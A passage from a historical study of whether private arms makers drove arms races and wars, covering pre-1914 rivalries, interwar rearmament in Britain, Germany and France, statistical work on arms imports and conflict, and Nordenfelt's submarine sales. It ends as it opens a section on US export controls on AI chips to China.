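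The years around 1904 also provide evidence against the claim that arms firms drove the land race. The historian David Herrmann, quoted in the reference work 1914-1918-online, described the growth of European armies at that time as "a steady peacetime development". Military leaders were then more aware of their constraints than of any need to expand quickly. Krupp, Schneider and Skoda were already in business and had the same interest in a larger market. If private profit were enough to start a land race, it should have started one by then. The situation had changed by 1912 because Russia had recovered and governments had come to fear, through a run of crises, that they were falling behind.

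The firms still mattered to the armies, though. France's quick-firing 75-millimetre field gun gave its artillery a great advantage in the late 1890s, and the other powers spent years catching up. Stevenson expects that spending on equipment would have been much larger if peace had lasted beyond 1914, particularly on fortresses and railways. So even if the arms makers had done little to start the land race, they could expect a good deal of business from it.

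How much the arms firms' role matters for the war depends on which arms race did more to cause it. Stevenson argues that the race between the armies contributed more directly to the outbreak of war than the naval race did. If so, private firms had relatively little at stake in the race that mattered most. But 1914-1918-online holds that the naval race helped turn a European war into a world war by drawing in Britain and, less directly, Turkey. On that view, the dreadnought builders bear more responsibility, at least to the extent that they increased the number of ships.

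### How far firms shaped what governments thought they needed

Few historians now doubt that firms bribed officials, spied on competitors and divided markets, and most agree that governments set the pace of the races before 1914. They still disagree about how freely governments decided. 1914-1918-online says that technology drove the competition and old rivalries fuelled it. If that is right, a company that offered one power a better gun could make the others feel compelled to buy something similar. Stevenson is more sceptical, and points out that many of the great advances, including the French field gun and HMS Dreadnought, came from state initiatives.

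The naval side is harder to settle, because the officials and the arms makers knew each other so well. *Armaments Firms, the State* argues that the Admiralty and the big firms collaborated more and more closely in the years before the war, and rejects the idea that the British state, as the main customer, simply dominated its suppliers. This makes it hard even to frame the question of what the Admiralty would have ordered without Vickers, because one would have to imagine an Admiralty that had never talked to Dawson, exchanged senior staff with the arms companies or relied on them to tell it how fast a gun turret could be built.

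Krupp's new workshops show how a firm could influence a rival government simply by expanding. Between 1903 and 1908 the company spent more than 28 million marks on enlarging its Essen plant, and every foreign officer who visited could see the building work. The Admiralty based its belief that Germany could outbuild Britain on what these officers saw. A Foreign Office official explained in 1909 that what the Germans said they had done mattered less than "what they can do when the need arises". By that standard, a larger factory was a threat whether or not anyone had ordered the guns.

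Even here it is hard to separate the firm from the state. On his visit in 1907, Dumas learned that two of Krupp's largest new workshops, each covering 22,000 square metres, were only for German navy and Prussian army orders. Krupp may have built them because it expected the government to buy more, or because the government had told it to get ready. The expansion that frightened the British Admiralty was, in effect, a commercial decision only if Krupp was acting on its own expectations.

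## Archives: arms firms and rearmament between the wars

By the height of the campaign against the merchants of death in the 1930s, many of the accused companies had been short of work for ten years. British yards had nearly £12 million of naval orders in hand before the Washington naval conference opened in late 1921. Six months after the treaty they had £721,000, a fall of 94 per cent. These figures come from *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a study of the industry based on company and government archives.

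### The industry after 1918

The treaty imposed a ten-year pause on most new battleships, but demand had been falling since the armistice. The navy's spending dropped from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £52.6 million in 1923–24. From 1920 until rearmament began in 1936, Britain launched an average of fewer than 20,000 tons of warships a year, compared with 135,000 in the five years before the First World War. State dockyards built more than half of the nineteen cruisers completed between 1922 and 1931. By 1933 Mulliner's old company in Coventry had gone out of business, and officials considered Vickers the only firm left that could take large orders of all kinds.

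The shipbuilders had good reason to oppose the Washington treaty, but their directors don't seem to have taken the danger seriously until the treaty was almost signed. The Admiralty had known for some time that it might have to cancel orders and made little attempt to warn them. Miller treats this as evidence that industrialists had little influence over decisions about naval orders. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled the Admiralty, though a firm that had known about the likely cancellations might have resisted more.

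Vickers had expected exports to help. In October 1918 its salesman Basil Zaharoff advised the company to offer the new states of eastern Europe their first public loans, "out of which we will of course be paid" for their weapons. Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*, a history of the region's arms trade, quotes the letter. Such a loan would let a poor country buy more weapons than its budget otherwise allowed. But Zaharoff assumed that these states would want to arm, even if the great powers objected. He had a point. When the League of Nations tried to control the arms traffic, Greece, Turkey and Romania led the resistance because they wanted to go on buying.

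### The Vickers–Armstrong merger

By June 1927 Vickers and Armstrong were operating at 40 per cent of capacity, and Armstrong owed the Bank of England £2.6 million. Arming All Sides' *Bailing Out the Private Sector* (2014) uses company and Cabinet papers to trace the rescue. The accountant Sir William Plender proposed merging the two companies' arms businesses. Vickers received two-thirds of the shares in the new company and Armstrong one-third, according to Grace's Guide, an industrial history site.

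Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, chaired the group of ministers who considered the plan. The army, navy and air departments all regarded it as a subsidy and opposed it. The Admiralty thought only two of Armstrong's sites were essential and suggested that Vickers buy them instead. Churchill went ahead without the departments' agreement and told the Bank's governor that the government was anxious to encourage such mergers.

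The profit guarantee looks more like a loan in the figures given by Arming All Sides, although the site describes the result as a bailout at the taxpayers' expense. The Sun Insurance Office paid the company £200,000 a year for five years, so profits evidently fell short of the insured £900,000 every year. In 1936 the company repaid £1,116,135, including 3 per cent interest. According to the site, the Bank used the insurer to disguise government support. But the Bank was still privately owned, and the clearest cost to the taxpayer was a cut in the duties on mergers.

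Even so, the companies and their bankers got help that the armed services had opposed. They influenced whether the firms survived, but that is different from influencing how many weapons Britain bought. The service departments would have preferred a definite programme of orders over several years, which might well have produced more arms than the merger did. The rescue may also have strengthened the company's interest in future arms races, because one condition reportedly restricted it to shipbuilding and heavy engineering, especially for the arms trade.

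### Krupp and German rearmament

In the last financial year before the First World War, weapons made up 54 per cent of Krupp's output. The Treaty of Versailles then limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Krupp turned to farm machinery, vehicles and consumer goods. It also secretly continued its artillery work through Swedish subsidiaries, helped by German government subsidies.

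The German army was evading the treaty too. In 1928 a Cabinet led by Social Democrats approved a secret rearmament programme, and by 1932 the army had planned a larger one. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and on 8 February he told his ministers that the armed forces must come first in public spending for the next four or five years.

Gustav Krupp at first opposed the Nazis. In 1929 he refused to let Hitler into the Krupp factory, reportedly because he feared Hitler would reveal its secret arms work. He changed sides once the Nazis were in power. On 20 February 1933, at a private meeting between Hitler and leading industrialists, he pledged a million marks to the election fund of the Nazis and their allies. The company received its first tank order, for 135 tanks, the same year.

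Krupp's money probably didn't buy the decision to rearm, since Hitler had announced his priorities to the Cabinet twelve days earlier. He had promised for years to overthrow Versailles and didn't need an arms maker to give him the idea. But the money helped pay for the election campaign that tightened his hold on the country, so Krupp bears some responsibility for what the regime went on to do.

Krupp's secret work before 1933 is a better example of a contributing cause. The company's engineers kept their skills and continued developing guns, which probably saved the army time once the orders came. In 1942 Gustav Krupp said he had deliberately preserved the company as an arms works for the future, "even if in camouflaged form". Hitler was then at the height of his power, so Krupp had good reason to exaggerate his foresight, but the company's work in Sweden shows that his claim was at least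 partly true.

After 1933 the Nazi government often treated industrialists roughly. It forced the aircraft designer Hugo Junkers to give up control of his company. In 1937, when private steelmakers objected to a plan to smelt low-grade German ore, Hermann Göring founded a state steelworks to do it. Yet the Nazis left most arms production in private hands. *Thwarting the "Merchants of Death" Accusation*, a comparative study of arms procurement by Eloranta and Wilson, suggests that the Nazis may have been more committed to private enterprise in this field than Britain or the United States. German firms could therefore own the factories and make large profits while the state decided how much to arm.

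### Did Skoda finance Hitler?

The Nye report repeated a claim from a debate in the French parliament that Skoda had financed Hitler's rise. The Senate committee added no evidence, but its report gave the claim more authority. According to *Merchants of Death*, Eugène Schneider, whose French company owned most of Skoda, provided the money, which reached Hitler through two Germans who were supposedly Skoda directors. Grant calls the allegations unsubstantiated and says that later research has not confirmed them.

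Paying for Hitler's rise to increase sales would have been very dangerous for Skoda, whose main works were in Czechoslovakia, close to the German border. Germany occupied them in March 1939. The story did have some logic, because Skoda's customers included Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, which might all buy more weapons if Germany became more threatening.

Grant also questions the assumption that Schneider controlled everything Skoda did. Schneider bought a majority of Skoda's shares in 1919, but a majority shareholder doesn't always direct a company's decisions. So even evidence that a Skoda director paid the Nazis wouldn't be enough to show that Schneider knew about it.

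### Foreign patents and engines

There is better evidence that Western companies helped Germany to rearm. In the late 1920s BMW began making an engine under licence from the American company Pratt & Whitney, and engines developed from it powered the Junkers 52, a transport aircraft that Germany also used as a bomber. The first prototype of the Messerschmitt 109 fighter flew in 1935 with a British Rolls-Royce engine.

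The British engine let the designers test the Messerschmitt fighter sooner, but it didn't make the aircraft possible, since those that entered service in 1937 had German Junkers engines. The American engine was dual-use, meaning it had both civilian and military uses, and airlines bought it too. A foreign licence could save Germany months or years of development. That fits the contributing-cause version of the thesis, but it doesn't show that a foreign company persuaded Germany to rearm.

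Campaigners also objected to an older arrangement between Krupp and Vickers. Krupp had licensed a shell fuse to Vickers in 1902, and after the First World War Krupp claimed royalties on fuses that Britain had fired at German soldiers. The money may have helped Krupp through the 1920s, but the German state's subsidies and later orders mattered far more to the firm's return as an arms maker.

### Britain, France and the Soviet Union

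British planning changed after Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The chiefs of the three services assessed the threats, and a supply committee worked out what industry would have to produce. In 1934 a committee of service chiefs and senior civil servants, with no arms makers among its members, identified Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and proposed a programme to repair Britain's defences. The Cabinet cut the total and gave a larger share to the air force.

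From 1933, though, officials consulted three industrialists on war planning and gave them secret information about it: Lord Weir, the shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow and the steelmaker Sir Arthur Balfour. Miller concludes that the three men gave honest and thoughtful advice and later influenced policy directly. But he also found that insiders used what they knew to build a business empire at a fraction of the normal cost. Officials had turned to the three men because Britain's capacity to make arms had shrunk so much, and most of the planning concerned how industry could meet needs the service chiefs had already identified.

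The timing of the orders is stronger evidence. The five battleships of the King George V class, ordered within a year under the rearmament programme that began in 1936, were worth almost as much to private firms as the whole naval programme from February 1922 to September 1931. The firms had wanted such orders just as badly in the 1920s, when their yards were empty, but Germany and Japan had since become much more dangerous.

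France's largest rearmament programme came from the left-wing Popular Front, a government that was nationalising arms factories under a law Parliament passed in August 1936. In September, two weeks after Germany doubled its term of military service, the government adopted a four-year army programme of 14 billion francs. The firms that stayed private could profit from it, but they can hardly have dictated policy to ministers who were expropriating their competitors.

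The Soviet Union had no private arms makers to lobby for rearmament, but an army commander, Mikhail Tukhachevsky, pressed for more weapons much as a salesman might have. In 1930 he called for tens of thousands of tanks, and Stalin dismissed the plan as unrealistic. After Japan occupied Manchuria, which posed a new threat, the government greatly expanded tank production, and in 1932 Stalin apologised to Tukhachevsky.

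The United States is a useful comparison because it had large private firms but felt relatively safe. Eloranta and Wilson calculate that its military spending fell from 2.6 per cent of national output in 1920 to 1.5 per cent in 1938, while Britain's rose from 3.1 to 6.5 per cent. American companies often lost even the orders that were available. Between 1925 and 1931 the navy ordered four submarines, all from its own yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, rather than from Electric Boat.

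### Edgerton's argument

In *Warfare State* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that the British state kept military spending high in the 1920s and deliberately maintained one of the world's strongest arms industries, part of which it owned. He was disputing the usual picture of interwar Britain as a disarmed country with a feeble arms industry. The government's arsenal at Woolwich employed about 7,000 people between the wars, more arms workers than any other employer except Vickers-Armstrongs. Grant supports Edgerton's view of spending, noting that Britain's defence budget rose between 1924 and 1929 and was higher per head than any other power's.

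This account and the empty order books seem to conflict because they involve different comparisons. The yards had lost most of their work since the war, while Britain was still spending heavily compared with its rivals. A large navy costs a great deal to run even when it orders few new ships, and state dockyards built some of the new ones. British firms also kept a large share of the world arms market, according to *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* (Packard, 2009).

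If Edgerton is right, the British government was an experienced buyer that made many of its own weapons and had its own reasons for wanting a strong arms industry. Private firms are then unlikely to have talked a peaceful, passive state into arming. But admirals and arsenal managers could press for orders too, so some of the suspicion directed at shareholders should shift to the state.

Packard goes further than Edgerton in separating the government from the firms. He found that ministers always put national interests ahead of the arms makers' concerns and never developed a policy to help the firms adjust to peace. The war had shown that ordinary factories could mass-produce weapons, which made specialist arms makers seem less important. The 1927 merger fits this view less well, because Churchill did help two of the firms, though he left Vickers and the Bank to do most of the reorganising.

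### Influence in a crisis

Arms firms probably have less influence over how much a great power buys when its government is most frightened. Generals and diplomats are then watching the rival closely, so a salesman's warning adds little to what ministers already know. Factories may also be so short of skilled workers and machine tools that another order only adds to the backlog.

The 1930s fit this expectation fairly well. But if fear were the main limit on firms' influence, British shipbuilders should have done better in the quieter 1920s, and they did much worse. In 1925 even the Admiralty had to fight the Treasury for new cruisers, and over two years it got only seven of the thirteen it had asked for. When ministers saw no urgent threat, a tight budget limited the firms' influence as effectively as the generals' own judgement did later.

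The firms had more power over prices. In 1926 the main British warship builders formed a secret cartel, agreeing on their bids and using codenames. It was still operating when the Royal Commission reported that the existence of such rings was "not established". Eloranta and Wilson argue that low spending prevented most serious collusion before rearmament, but Miller found in the shipbuilders' papers that the shortage of work had driven them to collude. As orders recovered in the 1930s, the cartel became one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its time. The Admiralty did not close it down until 1941.

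A frightened government may be hard to persuade that it needs more ships, yet still pay too much for the ones it orders because it needs them quickly and has few suppliers. But governments had some protection. In 1936 British aircraft makers worried that the public might demand nationalisation if they drove too hard a bargain over contracts.

Finland's case suggests that business can be closely involved in a small country's government even when that country fears its neighbour. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, yet members of the business associations made up the defence ministry's purchasing board, and domestic producers had a price advantage of up to 20 per cent over foreign competitors. Eloranta and Wilson attribute these close ties to the state's young and less independent institutions. The price advantage shows that Finnish firms could influence whom the army bought from and what it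 paid, but the Soviet Union gave Finland enough reason to arm without their influence.

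## Statistical studies of arms profits, arms sales and conflict

Archives can show what a firm did to win an order, but scandals attract historians, so the best-studied firms may not be typical. Statistical studies can cover more than a hundred firms or countries, including many that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. But most of these studies use data from after 1945, and most of the wars they cover are civil wars, so they provide only indirect evidence about arms races between great powers.

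### Share prices and embargoed wars

If arms makers profit from a war, their share prices should rise when the fighting gets worse. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) looked for this pattern during conflicts in eight countries under United Nations arms embargoes: Angola, Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan and the former Yugoslavia. Because the embargoes made arms sales to these countries illegal, a firm whose shares rose on news of fighting may have been breaking the law.

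They used an event study, which measures how a share price moves around a surprise. They chose eight events that made the fighting worse and ten that eased it. For each of 153 arms makers, they used the previous year's prices to estimate how the shares normally moved with the national stock market, then compared this with how the shares moved from the day before each event to the day after. If a share rose by 3 per cent when the market's movement predicted 2 per cent, its "abnormal return" was 1 per cent.

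DellaVigna and La Ferrara expected a company to risk less by breaking an embargo if it was based in a country with a lot of corruption. They therefore separated the companies by whether their home country was above or below the median for corruption, and found these average abnormal returns:

| Home country | Fighting got worse | Fighting eased |
|---|---|---|
| Less corrupt | −0.54% | +0.32% |
| More corrupt | +1.06% | −0.49% |

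With all the companies pooled, there was no significant effect, so investors didn't expect arms makers in general to gain when these wars escalated. The gains appear only after dividing the companies, so a sceptic might ask how many divisions the economists tried. But they got similar results when they divided the companies by how openly their home countries reported small-arms exports. The difference between the two groups also disappeared for 33 events outside an embargo, as one would expect if illegal sales caused it.

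The losses in the less corrupt countries matter just as much for the merchants-of-death thesis. DellaVigna and La Ferrara argue that worse fighting is likely to prolong an embargo and so delay the return of legal sales. If they are right, law-abiding arms makers have a financial interest in peace in countries under embargo.

They also estimated that the median company in a more corrupt country made about $1.7 million a year by selling to an embargoed country. This figure depends on their assumption that a typical event changed the demand for arms by 40 per cent.

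The study's main weakness is that it relies on investors knowing which companies were selling illegally. No company in the sample appeared in the UN's reports on embargo violations, which mostly named brokers. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also used a small number of events, which they chose partly by judgement. When they used a broader list of 35 events, the estimated effects were about half as large.

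Even if investors were perfectly informed, their reactions could show only which companies stood to gain from the fighting. Shares in a company that had secretly paid for an attack might rise as much as shares in one that merely had rifles in stock.

### Arms imports and the outbreak of war

Researchers who study arms sales have to deal with reverse causation, because a government that expects a war will buy weapons for it. *The build-up of coercive capacities* (Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work that mostly left this problem unsolved. Cassady Craft found that from 1945 to 1992 the world's arms transfers rose and fell with the number of wars under way, but had no meaningful relationship with the outbreak of new ones. We would expect this pattern if wars led to arms transfers rather than arms transfers leading to wars. William Durch studied 106 developing countries and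 concluded that arms transfers may contribute to wars between states but not to civil wars. Craft and Joseph Smaldone, however, found that arms imports did predict civil war in sub-Saharan Africa.

David Kinsella's *Conflict in Context* (1994) examined rivalries between states during the Cold War and tested whether arms deliveries helped to predict later conflict, after controlling for earlier conflict. Kinsella found such a link for Soviet deliveries to Egypt and Syria, but not for American deliveries to Israel. This method still can't rule out that a government ordered weapons because it was already planning to fight.

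Pamp and his colleagues tried to isolate arms purchases that governments didn't make because they expected a civil war. Ships, anti-submarine weapons, air defences and satellites are of little use against most rebels. But governments that buy them also tend to buy more aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and missiles, to keep their forces balanced. Suppose a government buys frigates because its neighbour has some, and buys tanks along with them. It didn't buy those tanks out of fear of rebels, so if civil war is then more likely, the tanks may be part of the reason.

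Pamp and colleagues studied 137 countries from 1949 to 2013. They used purchases of the first group of weapons to predict purchases of the second, then tested whether the predicted purchases made a civil war more likely. They also jointly estimated the effect of imports on the outbreak of war and the effect of an outbreak on imports. Both methods suggested that imports raise the risk of civil war. The joint estimates also showed that an outbreak increases imports, so reverse causation was a real problem.

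The size of the effect depended heavily on the country. For a poor, unstable country with a recent conflict and much of its population shut out of power, the predicted probability of a civil war breaking out was 59 per cent with no arms imports and 80 per cent with the largest imports in the data. For a rich, stable country, the same change raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. This fits the contributing-cause version of the thesis much better than the sole-cause version, since most of the risk in the unstable country was present even without arms imports.

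The argument depends on the frigates having no other connection with civil war. A military regime that spends heavily on every kind of weapon might also be the kind that provokes rebellions. Pamp and his colleagues found no separate relationship between the first group of weapons and outbreaks, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. Their estimate is also for weapons that governments bought for unrelated reasons, and weapons bought to deter rebels might have a different effect.

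Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, studied 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2022. They compared each country's arms deliveries with its own usual level and left out years when a war was already under way. A country at peace had, on average, a 3.2 per cent chance of a new civil conflict in a given year. Their main estimate implies that doubling an already large delivery was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in that risk in the same year.

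Balestra and Caruso also checked whether conflict in one year was related to deliveries in the following two years, and found no relationship. This makes it less likely that their result comes from governments rearming after a war has begun. But the test would not detect governments that bought weapons shortly before a war they saw coming, and Balestra and Caruso acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They looked for an outside influence on deliveries, as Pamp and his colleagues had done, but every candidate was too weak to use.

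These studies cover major weapons, and small arms may have a different effect. *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?* covers 146 countries from 1993 to 2014, and its abstract reports that importing small arms had no effect on the risk of civil conflict or even reduced it. The explanation it gives is that small arms can help a government keep order. Smuggled weapons probably don't appear in the import figures, so the result may hold only for recorded trade.

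There is less evidence on how weapons affect the severity of wars. John Sislin and Frederic Pearson found in three detailed case studies that new weapons led to more violence during ethnic conflicts. Pamp, Thurner and colleagues (2025) compiled data on the arsenals of 270 armed groups and found that better-armed rebels fought in more intense wars only if they had no outside support.

None of this work isolates private arms makers. Pamp's group and Balestra and Caruso both used figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimate the volume of weapons delivered, regardless of who made them. Pamp's group used Angola to illustrate a country at high risk. Angola's arms imports jumped in 1987, when its main supplier was the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories. Like the League's finding on the Chaco War, the results are evidence about the arms trade more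 than about private ownership. They don't show whether a salesman persuaded a government to buy.

The evidence is thinner for wars between states, which matter more for arms races. Atehortua Cardona, Thurner and Mehrl still describe it as mixed in a recent conference paper.

### Lobbying and military budgets

In economics, rent seeking means trying to obtain a privilege that only a government can grant, such as a protected contract. Eloranta (2009), in *Rent seeking and collusion in the military allocation decisions of Finland, Sweden, and Great Britain*, found evidence of it in all three countries between 1920 and 1938. It was strongest in Finland, where domestic producers had a price advantage. Swedish and British firms faced more efficient institutions and gained less.

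In his later article with Wilson, Eloranta was more sceptical about how much arms makers had achieved. Yet he also cited his own earlier work as evidence that domestic interest groups were often fairly successful at influencing military spending (Eloranta, 2017). The two statements are easier to reconcile because the influence he described included holding spending down as well as pushing it up. The economic historian Mark Harrison, summarising the 2009 study in his lecture *The Cold War* (Harrison, 2019), notes that domestic firms wanted both a larger share of military orders and lower taxes. A manufacturer with few military customers had good reason to care more about taxes. Rent seeking could therefore determine who won the orders, and at what price, without increasing the military budget.

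Robert Higgs and Anthony Kilduff compared changes in US defence spending during the Cold War with opinion polls. They found that the most important single factor in predicting a change in spending was a change, a year earlier, in the balance between people who wanted more spending and people who wanted less. This is weaker evidence against the influence of arms makers than it looks because, as Harrison points out, companies and politicians were competing to persuade the public that it faced threats. If a company's war scare worked, its influence would show up in the polls and would be counted as the effect of public opinion.

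Higgs and Ruben Trevino examined shareholders' returns instead, and found that from 1970 to 1989 investors in American defence contractors earned more than the risk could explain, by "a huge margin". Harrison warns that the statistical methods in both studies would probably not meet modern standards. In any case, high returns may reflect generous prices on weapons the government would have bought anyway, much as British shipbuilders profited from their cartel in the 1930s.

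Event studies can also measure what investors think a political connection is worth. Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German companies that had supported the Nazis before 1933 rose in value when Hitler took power. By contrast, the shares of companies associated with Dick Cheney, the American vice president who had run the military contractor Halliburton, did not move when he had heart attacks. Investors may have thought that his personal connections brought the companies little, or that he was likely to recover. These studies can't show whether military budgets grew, because a connection may raise a company's value by winning it contracts that would otherwise have gone to competitors.

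### Why investors and bankers feared war

Lenders have a strong reason to fear war, though some critics in the 1930s blamed bankers along with the arms makers. A government bond pays a fixed sum each year. If war brings inflation, the payments buy less, and if the government loses, they may stop. So the price of its bonds tends to fall when investors expect a war, and existing holders lose money.

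The historian Niall Ferguson used these prices in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (2006), which covers 1848 to 1914. He found that political crises moved bond prices less after about 1880 than in earlier decades. Investors in London showed little sign of expecting a great war until the last week of July 1914, when prices fell sharply and stock exchanges began to close.

The calm before that week shows only that financiers didn't foresee a war. Their losses and their behaviour at the end of July are better evidence that they opposed it. On 31 July Lord Rothschild, whose family bank was among the most important in Europe, asked The Times to tone down its articles in favour of British intervention, but the paper refused.

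Jonathan Kirshner argued in *Appeasing Bankers* (2007) that financiers are among the most cautious groups in any country about going to war, because war threatens the stable prices, balanced budgets and steady exchange rates they want. His cases include the United States before its war with Spain in 1898, Japan between the world wars and Britain during the Falklands crisis of 1982. These are case studies rather than a statistical sample, so they can't establish how often bankers favour peace. They also suggest that bankers have limited influence, because all three countries went to war anyway.

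A banker's view of a war may also change once it has begun. J. P. Morgan & Company gained a stake in an Allied victory by arranging the Allies' loans after 1914, even if it would have preferred peace in July of that year.

Harrison charted the Dow Jones index of American shares around eight dates between 1914 and 2001 to see whether business as a whole expected to profit from war, and concluded that it apparently did not. But the chart is a rough test. Each step on its scale doubles the index, so a rise of 5 per cent would hardly be visible. The line for 1914 is centred on 25 June and ends in early July, more than two weeks before Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum. And American investors clearly did see an opportunity in September 1939. On the 5th, the first day of trading after Britain and France declared war, the Dow rose by about 7 per cent. The United States was neutral then,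 and investors could remember how much the Allies had bought from American companies in the previous war.

German companies' profits during the First World War were lower than many people believed. Joerg Baten and Rainer Schulz studied a wide sample of large firms and found that profits, adjusted for inflation, fell in about the same proportion as wages. Some arms makers may have done very well despite this average, since a shipyard can prosper in a war that ruins a bank or an exporter. Evidence that most businesses lose from war therefore counts against the idea that capitalists in general want it, but much less against the charge that a few arms makers do.

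Even companies that could expect large military orders were sometimes reluctant to take them. Eloranta and Wilson note that in the 1930s many American business leaders thought peace was better for their profits, and that in 1941 much of American industry still hesitated to convert to war work. Many executives distrusted Roosevelt's government and feared being left with factories that nobody would need after the war. To win them over, the government offered faster tax write-offs, paid for many of the new plants and relied less on competitive bidding. According to Higgs, the share of War Department orders placed by direct negotiation was 13 per cent in the year to June 1940 and 74 per cent over the following eight months.

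## Trade records: selling to rival states, from Nordenfelt submarines to AI chips

Unlike country totals for arms deliveries, records of individual sales with a named buyer and a date can show which of two rivals bought first. They sometimes also show whether the weapon worked. The most famous sequence of sales to rivals began in the 1880s with a steam-powered submarine.

### One submarine for Greece, two for Turkey

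Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish industrialist based in London, sold machine guns before he took up submarines with George Garrett, an English clergyman and inventor. In 1885 he demonstrated their first boat to officers from many countries. The large navies turned it down, but Greece bought it on generous terms. The Ottoman Empire then ordered two bigger boats of about 100 tons and launched the first, the Abdülhamid, on 6 September 1886.

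Steam power was poorly suited to submarines. Before diving, the crew had to shut down the furnace and seal the funnel, then run the engine on heat stored in tanks of hot water. The boats were also hard to keep level, because loose water ran towards whichever end dipped and made it dip further. US naval intelligence thought the first one capable of "dangerous and eccentric movements". The Abdülhamid was the first submarine to fire a torpedo underwater, but neither country ever used its boats in combat.

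In popular accounts, one of the Turkish boats reared up during a torpedo test and sank stern first. The Abdülhamid stayed on the Turkish navy's books until 1910, so if it was the boat in the story, someone must have raised it. Nordenfelt also built one larger boat for the Russian market, but it ran aground off Jutland in 1888 on its way to Russia, and the Russian navy refused to pay for it. The same accounts often wrongly describe Russia as buying two submarines in response to the Turkish ones.

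The submarine race between Greece and Turkey stopped after a single exchange. Greece bought one submarine, Turkey ordered two, and Greece waited more than twenty years before buying another. A state that always answered one submarine with two would have a reaction coefficient, k, of 2 in Richardson's equations, and the race would escalate without limit.

The Ottoman government also had its own reasons to worry about Greece. In September 1885 Bulgaria united with the Ottoman province of Eastern Rumelia, and Greece mobilised its army to demand territory in compensation. The great powers blockaded Greek ports in May 1886 to make it stand down. Ottoman ministers who heard in those months that Greece had acquired a submarine would have seen the danger without a salesman's help. But a salesman may have persuaded them to respond by buying two submarines, when torpedo boats and harbour defences would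 probably have protected them better.

### How much of this was Zaharoff's work?

Fortune's 1934 exposé credited the Turkish sale to Basil Zaharoff. Some of his career is well documented. Nordenfelt hired him as an agent in October 1877, and he worked for Vickers from 1897 to 1927. The Nye Committee's papers show that he collected commissions of 5 to 7 per cent on American submarines sold to Spain. His 1918 letter about lending new states money to buy from Vickers also survives.

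The familiar accounts of his pitch to the Ottoman government, however, report the outcome and add a conversation without citing a letter or minute to support it. His known movements also fit poorly with the image of an agent working patiently in Constantinople. In 1883 he was working for a shipping business in Galway, Ireland. In 1885 he married an heiress in Philadelphia while posing as a prince, and detectives then pursued him to Rotterdam for bigamy. He could have reached Constantinople in time to sell a submarine, but someone else at Nordenfelt's company may have done more of the work.

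Writers have also credited Zaharoff with things other people did. Some accounts connect him with the plan to place a false report about French machine guns in a Paris newspaper, though the letter came from the Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken. In another story, an unknown person kept Hiram Maxim's representatives out all night before a trial against Nordenfelt's gun, and people who retell it usually assume this was Zaharoff. If he did sabotage Maxim, he only took business from a competitor.

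### Small navies and borrowed money

The submarine story suggests that arms firms had most influence over governments that were poor, made few weapons and could be alarmed by a rival's single purchase. In *Rulers, guns, and money*, Grant (2007) studied such buyers across several continents before 1914. He argues that the firms followed their own interests and persuaded their home governments that sales abroad brought prestige and influence over the buyer. He rejects the older view that arms dealers were agents of their own countries.

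Grant also covers the naval race between Argentina and Chile in the 1890s, when the two countries disputed a long border in the Andes and bought their warships from European yards. According to the historian Geoffrey Wawro's summary of Grant's findings, Latin American governments admitted their purchases were foolish but went ahead out of "pride, patriotism, and graft". A foreign company could supply the graft, but the pride and patriotism would have existed without it.

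Argentina and Chile ended the race themselves, with British mediation, in May 1902. They agreed not to order new warships for five years without giving eighteen months' notice, and to dispose of those under construction. Britain bought two battleships intended for Chile, and Japan bought two cruisers intended for Argentina, just before its war with Russia. The builders would have preferred the race to continue, but they couldn't prevent the agreement. (The ships still went to navies that were arming against someone, so the agreement did less for the world's total than for South America's.)

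A second race began when British yards started work on two dreadnoughts for Brazil in 1907. Argentina responded by ordering two from American yards, and Chile ordered two from Armstrong. Argentina's navy played the shipbuilders off against one another, much as the League's critics later accused arms firms of doing to countries. It asked the shipbuilders for designs, picked out the best features and then made them all bid again on a combined version.

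Brazil ordered a third dreadnought from Armstrong but then found it too expensive. The Ottoman Empire bought the unfinished ship around the end of 1913 with a loan from a Paris bank. The Ottomans had just lost a war in which the Greek navy controlled the Aegean, and they still disputed several islands with Greece. Greece responded by buying two older battleships in 1914 from the US government, which had no shareholders and was happy to get rid of the ships.

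A supplier might matter more to a poor state than to Britain or Germany because it can arrange credit. A loan lifts, at least for a while, the spending limit that would keep a poor state from responding to its rival, so a company that arranges one can enlarge an arms race without mentioning the rival. The Ottoman purchase fits this pattern closely. Brazil shows, however, that a government that borrows for warships may soon have to sell them.

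The firms' influence over the choice of supplier is easier to establish. Grant's *Corruption and Transparency in the Global Arms Business, 1870-1914* proposes a scale for judging it. At one end, officers test the weapons in the field and the government follows its formal bidding procedure. At the other, bribes or political pressure override the results. The scale is useful for studying why an army chose Krupp over Schneider, but it doesn't measure whether the army needed the guns.

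Arms firms seem to have had the most room to add to a race in small importing states, where they could offer credit and ready-built ships and bribe officials. Electric Boat's and Vickers's letters about Chile and Peru after 1918 support this. But the quarrels between these states were older than the sales. In his review of Grant's book, Jeffrey Engel put diplomatic struggles first among the things Grant describes, with the firms then competing for the contracts.

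### American chips for China

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use to build their models. Until 2022 it sold them to Chinese companies much as it did to anyone else. In October of that year the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export the most powerful ones to China, and tightened the rules a year later. The stated reason was China's military modernisation, including AI for weapons systems, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

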